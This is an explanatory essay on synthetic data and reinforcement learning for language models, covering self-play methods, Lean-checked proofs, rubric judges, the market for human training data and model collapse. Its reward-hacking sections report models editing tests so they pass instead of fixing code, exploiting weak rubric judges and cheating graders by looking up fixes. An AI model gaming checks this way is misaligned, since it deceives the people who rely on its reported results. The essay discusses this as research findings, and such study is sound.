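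Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which is equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

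AlphaProof is good evidence that checked attempts can make up for a shortage of human examples. It needed over ten times as many human-written problems as DeepSeek lists for R1, but nobody had to write formal proofs for them. The evidence covers competition mathematics, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the November 2025 *Nature* paper on the method acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

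### Absolute Zero and tasks that a model invents

AlphaProof still needed a million problems from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them by having a language model invent programming tasks and then solve them.

Each task has three parts: a program, an input and the output. Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. With the input [3, 1, 3], it returns [1, 3]. The model writes the program and the input, and the computer runs the program to get the output, so nobody has to supply the answer. Hiding one of the parts makes an exercise:

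- Given the program and the input, the model predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that works. Any such input counts, so [1, 1, 3] would do as well as [3, 1, 3].
- Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes the program, which the computer then tests on further inputs.

Before using a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky operations and gives the same output twice.

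The same model learns both to set tasks and to solve them. It earns a reward for solving a task when the computer confirms its answer. The reward for setting a task is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if none do. For example, the reward is 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed and 0.125 if seven do. The tasks can therefore get harder as the model improves, unlike the fixed collections that DeepSeek and Microsoft used.

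Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input. They used two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters each, one general and one specialised in code, and tested them on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares models trained by self-play with two models that other researchers had trained on problems written by humans.

| Starting model | Further training | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
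|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| General | Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 mathematics problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Code | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Code | Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Code | AceCoder, 22,000 programming problems | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |

In the headline result, a model trained by self-play, with no human problems, averaged 1.8 points above the previous best. But it started from the code model, while the previous best started from the general model and was trained on 57,000 human problems. When both methods start from the general model, training on human problems scores higher, 48.6% to 46.8%. Alibaba's own conventionally trained version of the general model scores 46.7% without either method.

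The improvement in mathematics is more impressive, because the model practised only on programs. The code model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, whereas models trained on human programming problems gained 0.65 on average. Memorised test questions, which inflated some results with Qwen models, can't explain all of the gain. The model improved by 19.1 points on Minerva, and Wu and colleagues had found that a related Qwen model could complete almost none of the questions in that test from memory.

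More capable starting models also gained more from self-play. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, and the smallest levelled off on tasks like those in training while the others were still improving. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human problems. The "zero" in the method's name refers to the last stage of training, and all these models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

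### R-Zero and what happens without an exact check

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to mathematics problems written in English. It starts with two copies of a base model. One, the Challenger, learns to write problems that are difficult but not impossible for the other, the Solver. No program can work out the answer to a problem in plain English, so R-Zero takes the Solver's most common answer as correct. The Solver then trains on that answer, the Challenger adapts to the improved Solver, and the process repeats.

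The *R-Zero* project page gives the average mathematics score after each round:

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 54.7% |

At least three quarters of the gain came in the first round, and three rounds are too few to tell whether the process can continue. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds on the smaller model. They measured its score at 46.2% at the start, 49.1% at its peak in the third round and 34.6% by the tenth.

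Much of the trouble came from the problems themselves. According to GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, 76.5% of a sample of problems were valid in the first round, but only 39.5% were by the fifth. The rest were ambiguous, contradictory or missing a condition. R-Zero made this worse by keeping only problems on which the Solver's answers partly agreed. This was meant to select problems of suitable difficulty, but a question with no right answer can also produce partial agreement. For example, if a problem asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 but doesn't give the angle between them, some answers will be 6, based on an assumed right angle, and others will differ. Only 28% of the fifth-round problems that passed this filter were valid.

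To test whether the invalid problems hurt performance, Li and colleagues trained the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems: the original, and one in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid problems. The model averaged 49.9% when trained on the repaired set and 46.5% when trained on the original.

The Challenger's problems also became repetitive. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round, and R-Zero's safeguard missed much of the repetition because it compared the problems' wording rather than their mathematics. By the tenth round, the Solver's most common answer was correct on 2% of the valid problems. R-Zero was a small example of model collapse, in which each round trained on the previous round's mistakes.

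Their improved method, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to recognise invalid problems and uses a fixed copy of the base model to detect repeated ones. This prevented the collapse, and the score never fell below R-Zero's best. But the model barely improved after the early rounds, going from a best score of 51.6% in the first five to 51.9% in the tenth. The majority answer was still right on only 55% of valid problems. R-Quest also relied on an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the examples that taught the Solver to reject bad problems, and the Solver kept practising on some of them in every round.

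Other successors apply self-play to new subjects. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model generates a visual problem, another writes code to draw the picture, and a third solves the problem. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information, and attributes earlier methods' weakness on open-ended questions partly to a lack of varied data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) returns to using a little human data to guide an R-Zero-style loop.

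Inventing problems therefore works best when a program can supply the answer. R-Zero's decline doesn't count against learning from proofs checked by Lean, because Lean stays accurate even as the model makes more mistakes. But repetition would still be a danger, since a model can write endless correct proofs of almost the same thing.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The experiments above used small models and mostly familiar kinds of problems. In late 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

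On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge published no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, one of them in 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

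Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician made public a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. Four days later, mathematicians were still working through it. The two cases show how much faster an exact checker can check a result, which is why it is so useful for training.

In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and it reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Each result used roughly three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro request. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of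 them had Lean code.

These results show that models can go beyond what people have already written. No published text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to reproduce. It is much harder to say how much of this ability came from synthetic data, because neither company has published an account of its model's training data. OpenAI released the prompts for ten of its proofs and condensed summaries of the model's attempts, but these don't describe how it trained the model.

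Reinforcement learning on checked proofs is a natural explanation, but better pretraining and more computing power per problem could also have contributed. Earlier mathematics contributed too. In August, Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credits decades of research by mathematicians as the basis for that result.

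Training later models on such proofs could ease the shortage of high-quality data in very hard mathematics, but the proofs would add little to the total amount of text. At ten tokens a line, 17 million lines of Lean come to 170 million tokens, less than a millionth of Epoch's estimate of the stock of human text.

### What still depends on people

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that this is the statement they meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Setting a, b and c to zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the coded statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

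A mistake like this does little harm in AlphaProof's training, where a false statement is still a usable exercise, but it is serious when somebody announces a result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that this code did, and some of it proved only an intermediate result.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many written by AI because Mathlib did not have them. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

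The Riemann hypothesis was easier because its statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the human project that put it there. Experts had vetted the statement before Claude produced a proof, and volunteers then used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The proof also builds on the rest of Mathlib. A model with an exact checker can build a great deal on such a library, but people wrote the definitions that made the check meaningful.

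Checkers can have bugs too, and a model that trains against a faulty one could learn to exploit the fault. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models got much better at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

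Most reasoning training checks only final answers, so it can reward faulty reasoning. In Absolute Zero, a lucky guess at a program's output earns the same reward as a careful calculation. Lean removes this problem only for work that a person or model has written in Lean.

People also still decide which mathematics is worth the effort. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but they warn that doing it badly in a rush would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Mathematicians hope that Alpöge's proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere, but according to Williams it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. For the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 4,000 problems, at least, the models did not have to decide what was worth working on, because mathematicians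 had been posing and refining those questions for generations.

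## Work without an exact automatic check

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can decide whether a legal brief is persuasive or whether a research plan deserves a year of someone's time. A model can still write thousands of attempts at such tasks, but another model usually has to pick out the good ones, and that model makes mistakes. Those mistakes are the main reason to doubt that synthetic data can help with other work as much as it has helped with mathematics.

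### How a few errors spoil the data

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a set of hard tasks and gets 200 right. If the verifier accepts all 200 and also accepts 1% of the 9,800 wrong attempts, it keeps 298 attempts, of which 67% are right. If it accepts 5% of the wrong ones, it keeps 690, of which 29% are right.

More generally, let p be the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. The share of right answers in the data it keeps is then

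p / (p + f(1 − p)).

| Wrong attempts accepted | Kept data that is right, if 2% of attempts are right | Kept data that is right, if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 29% | 95% |
| 20% | 9% | 83% |

The same verifier can be good enough for easy tasks and useless for hard ones, and developers most need new data for the hard ones. A second verifier helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but adds little if both accept the same wrong attempts. If their mistakes are independent and each accepts 5% of wrong attempts, only 0.25% of the wrong attempts, or about 25, would pass both, and 89% of the kept data would be right.

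Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often real model graders make this kind of mistake. They had several models check answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria, then compared each model's verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

| Grader | Criteria wrongly passed, medicine | Criteria wrongly passed, science |
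|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so the error rate on criteria that an answer failed must be higher. For example, if the answers failed half the criteria, GPT-5 wrongly marked almost 9% of the failed criteria in medicine as met. But each verdict covers only one criterion, and an answer has to meet many of them to score well, so these figures don't directly give the error rate for whole answers.

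Some wrong training data does little harm. When Microsoft retrained its models on their own earlier solutions, wrong solutions worked about as well as right ones. But the model that wrote those solutions had already learned to reason from fairly accurate rewards, and a model still learning a skill depends more on that accuracy.

### Reward hacking

In the example above, the verifier accepted a fixed share of the wrong attempts. Reinforcement learning can make that share grow, because the model learns which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as a sum:

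score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias can come from anything that raises the score without improving the answer, such as extra length, flattery or an assurance that the answer meets every requirement. Suppose one answer deserves 0.6 and scores 0.6, while a worse one deserves 0.5 but gains 0.2 from its confident tone. The worse answer scores 0.7, so training makes answers like it more common. Averaging over many attempts tends to cancel out noise, but not this bias.

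This can happen even in programming, where the checks are unusually good. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code. Anthropic noticed and partly corrected this, but the released model still did it. Anthropic greatly reduced such behaviour in Claude 4 by improving the practice environments, making the rewards clearer and monitoring the model.

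### Rubrics and model judges

The older substitute for an exact check is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to predict which they would prefer. The network then scores answers during reinforcement learning. It needs a great many comparisons, and it tends to pick up superficial preferences for things like length and formatting. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training against such a network eventually lowered the answers' scores from a more reliable reward model. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery partly to training on users' preferences.

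Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics, which break a good answer down into separate criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has nearly 50,000 criteria, and more than 260 physicians helped write them. For a question about an unresponsive neighbour, the answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, along with 16 other things. A model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

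(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

If the pulse check and CPR each had a weight of 1 and the defibrillator 0.7, an answer that left out only the defibrillator would score 2 / 2.7, or about 0.74. A rubric whose only criterion is that the final answer matches a stored one is ordinary RLVR, so rubrics generalise the method used for mathematics.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to judge its answers. In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. This produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA Diamond over training in which the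 judge marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

A second experiment, with 3,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions from HealthBench, compared the sources of guidance:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark without guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge compares each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
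| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as well as people did. Rubrics that models wrote without one still beat the unguided judge by eight points, so a model can supply useful guidance about medicine by itself. The reference answers added another four points.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench tests, so part of the improvement on HealthBench could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller improvement on GPQA is less open to this problem, because those questions are multiple choice.

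Mahmoud and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later examined that weakness. They trained a Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. At regular intervals, they had three leading models from different companies check the answers against the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With the weaker judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine early in training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

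The false credits eventually made the model worse. Under the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the scores the judge gave kept rising almost to the end. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose throughout training. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

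The judges' most common mistake was to pass a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. They also gave credit for points an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Two such judges may therefore often be wrong about the same answers, which would make a second opinion less useful than the earlier calculation suggests.

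Even an accurate judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When strong models compared answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to those produced after training, even when the training had used the strong judge. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No criterion in these datasets had a negative weight, so an answer could usually add a false statement without losing credit. The judges in this comparison were also models, but they agreed with human graders on individual criteria at a rate within the range found between people.

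Researchers have found partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model never has a fixed target to exploit. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on a research test. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. Rubrics can also help where an exact check exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

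In these experiments, the best results came from using a judge much stronger than the model being trained. The developer of the strongest model has no such judge. The developer can give its own judge more time or better guidance, but people still have to supply any knowledge the judge lacks.

### What developers pay people for

Developers have been buying more human expertise since reasoning models appeared. In one of the best-documented cases, OpenAI's Project Mercury, more than 100 former investment bankers built financial models in Excel and wrote the instructions for them, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). They earned $150 an hour and were expected to submit one model a week. A reviewer gave feedback, and the banker had to fix any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. The instructions covered even margin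 widths and italics for percentages.

The project helps fill a gap in the data's coverage by supplying the steps missing from finished spreadsheets. At one financial model per person per week, 100 bankers would produce only about 5,200 a year.

Developers also need places for models to practise. An RL environment for office work might be a copy of Excel or an online shop, with hundreds of tasks and a grader for each. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments and found that demand had spread from mathematics and programming to business tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies that had started selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports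 high hourly rates for specialists.

| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One practice task with a grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Former investment banker | $150 an hour | El Chmouri |
| Lawyer | $400 an hour | PYMNTS |

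Rubrics also take a lot of work. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 investigation in The Verge, reports that people often spend ten hours or more refining a single rubric, and that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, about a year's work for 500 people. At Project Mercury's rate, they would cost $150 million.

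Nobody has good figures for total spending. Investors and others in the industry told The Verge that it was over $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay that argues for much larger investment, estimates purchases from outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year and forecasts that they will grow more than tenfold by 2030.

Individual suppliers report similar growth. Mercor, which finds experts for AI developers, earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build the large models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises these figures from a financial document obtained by The Information. In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation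 a year earlier, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Handshake, a competitor that began as a job site for graduates, reached annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $550 million, according to *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg).

This spending is strong evidence against the claim that making the data takes little new human input, at least outside mathematics. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if the developers were right about where AI is going, the need for human data would fall as models improved. So far it has risen. But higher spending doesn't prove that synthetic data is failing. Developers may be buying more tasks because each one is worth more, now that a task that once gave a model a single worked solution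 to train on can produce hundreds of scored attempts.

#### Whether money removes the shortage

If developers can buy the data they need, it is a cost but not a bottleneck. They have room to spend more. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, an essay by Kang, appears to contradict these figures. But the $19 billion covers all of OpenAI's research and development, and the gap is much smaller for reinforcement learning alone. At $2,000 each, the upper end of the usual price range, $1 billion buys 500,000 tasks. One supplier estimates that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing power, so training on all of them would cost $1.2 billion, about as much as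 the tasks themselves.

Spending more improves quality more slowly. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Developers have to make sure that contractors don't secretly use a language model to write the tasks, or they end up paying expert rates for unchecked synthetic data. The graders also need many rounds of correction, because models find ways to cheat. For example, in one kind of programming task, a model could look up the fix in a later version of the same software.

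Tasks also become less useful as a model improves. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. As with DeepSeek's mathematics problems, a better model therefore needs new and harder tasks. People with the right expertise have to write them, and there are fewer such people as the tasks get harder.

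In some fields, experts disagree about what good work is. Suppliers told The Verge that law was popular with developers but harder to check than finance or software engineering. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and handles conflicting values poorly. Paying more lawyers to review a brief would produce more opinions, and perhaps a better average, but not a fact to check the brief against.

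Journalists have doubted whether the boom can last. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, notes that the suppliers lack any lasting advantage over one another. That is a problem for their investors, but it doesn't show that developers need less expertise. Spending was still growing as of late 2026. It has produced steady progress in one kind of work after another, so the total cost depends on how much training on one kind of work helps a model with the next.

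### Whether skills carry over to other work

If a model could learn to do office work in general from 500,000 tasks, $1 billion would be a low price. But if it learned from each task only how to do that task and similar ones, 500,000 tasks spread over a thousand occupations would provide only 500 per occupation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared progress before and after reasoning models on four measures:

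| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks | Yes |
| Length of software tasks that models complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR | Yes |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems | No |

On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and ordinary models fitted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. On WeirdML, a single line for all the models fitted best.

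WeirdML is an exception because a computer can score it exactly, so the lack of a verifier can't explain the result. Epoch suggests that the test's conditions may matter, since a model gets only five chances to submit working code and has no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't trained models under those conditions. If so, even a modest change from the training tasks can remove the benefit. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

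The four measures provide little evidence about work that is hard to check. The three that show faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming, and Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated similarly.

The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* is pessimistic. It argues that models do well at what developers train them on, show no notable signs of generalisation, and remain weak where data is sparse, private or impossible to verify. It attributes their success in programming mainly to the huge record of software development on the web, which includes failed attempts, discussions and corrections. Science lacks such a record, because papers report results but seldom the abandoned experiments and arguments behind them. A founder gave Barber and Denain a milder version of this view, saying that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer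 as well to other abilities.

That essay goes too far in denying generalisation. In Absolute Zero, practice on programs raised a model's mathematics score by 15 points. The Qwen model that Gunjal and colleagues trained on written science answers also improved on multiple-choice questions. Patel and AJ describe a case further from mathematics, in which OpenAI used synthetic data and a model judge with a rubric to teach its reasoning models when to refuse a request. OpenAI reported that the training generalised strongly to safety situations unlike those in the data. But all these examples involve related skills, and none shows that practising algebra teaches a model an unrelated skill such as running a business.

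Research judgement is a harder test, since the value of an idea may not be clear for years. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. In August, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

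A judge that is right 60% of the time can still provide some training signal, because out of 100 comparisons, 60 push the model in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one. A judge that is right 50% of the time provides none, however many comparisons it makes. AI systems produced proofs of famous theorems in the same months, so ability in mathematics evidently didn't carry over to this kind of judgement. But a test of 92 pairs in one field isn't conclusive, and the right answers are themselves open to dispute, since experts agree only 77% of the time.

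Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Their description fits the results above, where models have gained most in subjects with exact checks.

### Data above the best human level

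So far, people have been able to help because they could do the task, or at least judge it, better than the model. Forethought considers what happens when they can't, and calls the best data that developers can get from human experts or their work the "human-quality ceiling". A skilled student's solution is below the ceiling, a leading expert's step-by-step demonstration is about level with it, and a demonstration better than any human's would be above it.

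Most improvements in data quality have brought poor data closer to this ceiling. Filtering web pages removes text far below it. Project Mercury pays experts for work near it. Some companies build environments in which a model has to reproduce complex software that people have written, so the finished program serves as a guide. In all these cases, the developer only has to extract quality that already exists in people's knowledge or products.

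Above the ceiling, there is no better human work to collect, so AI systems have to construct better data themselves. One way is the cycle Gwern described for o1, in which a model thinks for a long time and its successor learns from the results. Models could also build practice environments that require better software than any that exists. Forethought expects this to take more computing power and time than collecting human work, so progress would slow when AI passes the ceiling.

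Forethought doesn't expect progress to stop. Its argument is about a period when AI does most AI research and each generation of models helps to build the next. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months with human data available. If constructing the data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress still accelerates, because each improvement takes half as long as the last. This assumes that the delay stays at 50%. It could grow with each improvement if checking gets harder as the work gets better.

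A related problem arises when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind almost all language models, from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people wrote after the original paper. A new design would have no such material. An AI system could write it, but Forethought notes that models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. It expects this problem to shrink once models can learn from far fewer examples.

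Forethought also has an answer to the evidence on transfer. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either game. Human or AI researchers could therefore develop a better learning method on tasks that computers can check, then use it to learn other jobs from a modest amount of real experience. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of it. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, since their private knowledge is often their advantage over competitors. Nobody has yet produced a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does, so this part of the argument is a forecast.

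#### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for constructing data above the ceiling assumes, as Forethought states, that it is easier to make hard challenges and verify the answers than to solve them. For some tasks this is clearly true. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model to factor the product. A programmer can require a program to give the same answers as an existing one and run ten times faster, without knowing how to write such a program. People already build environments that produce better solutions than their own.

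The premise is weaker where the check depends on judgement. A rubric covers only what its author thought of. If a model gives a better answer than the reference, a judge using the rubric may mark it down, and training will then push the model back towards what the author knew. Mahmoud and colleagues found a related failure well below expert level, where accurate grading against a rubric still favoured worse answers.

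Some work may take longer to check than to do. A model can write a fifty-page market analysis in minutes, but checking it means tracing the figures, testing the assumptions and looking for what it left out. A wrong report is harder to reject when it is fluent, and reward hacking tends to produce reports that are fluent but wrong.

Often, though, trying an idea eventually shows whether it works. Forethought's argument is mainly about AI research, where a developer can run an experiment and measure whether a new method works. Results like those from *TASTE* are then less of an obstacle, because a model that can't tell a good proposal from a bad one could try both, although this takes computing power and time. A thousand day-long experiments could run in parallel and finish in a day, but business strategies or public health programmes might take ten years to show their results, and a model practising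 on them would have to wait that long for its first rewards.

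## Model-written text in pretraining

Developers can add to the supply of pretraining text by having a model write it, which reasoning training like o1's does not do. This use of synthetic data bears most directly on the shortage of text. However, ordinary prose has no correct answer to check it against, so one model's mistakes and habits can pass unnoticed into the next.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, is the best-known warning about training on model-written text. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a dataset as large as the original. They trained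 the next generation of the model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process.

They measured the damage in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the later generations saw none of the original articles, their perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models became only slightly worse.

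Over successive generations, more of the text consisted of passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, while a small but growing part consisted of passages it would never have produced. Given a paragraph about medieval church towers, the earliest models continued with text about architecture, but the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. The models generated text by comparing five candidate continuations at a time and keeping the most probable, so each dataset covered a narrower range of text than the model could have produced. This probably caused some of the shift toward high-probability passages.

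The same thing happens to a bell curve. Draw n numbers from a curve with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from that one, and repeat. The mean of a sample lies slightly too close to the sample's own numbers. On average, it misses the true mean by a squared distance of σ²/n, and the variance measured around it is too small by the same amount:

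expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ².

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, 99% is left.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to remove this bias, but that doesn't prevent the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, almost the same as before.

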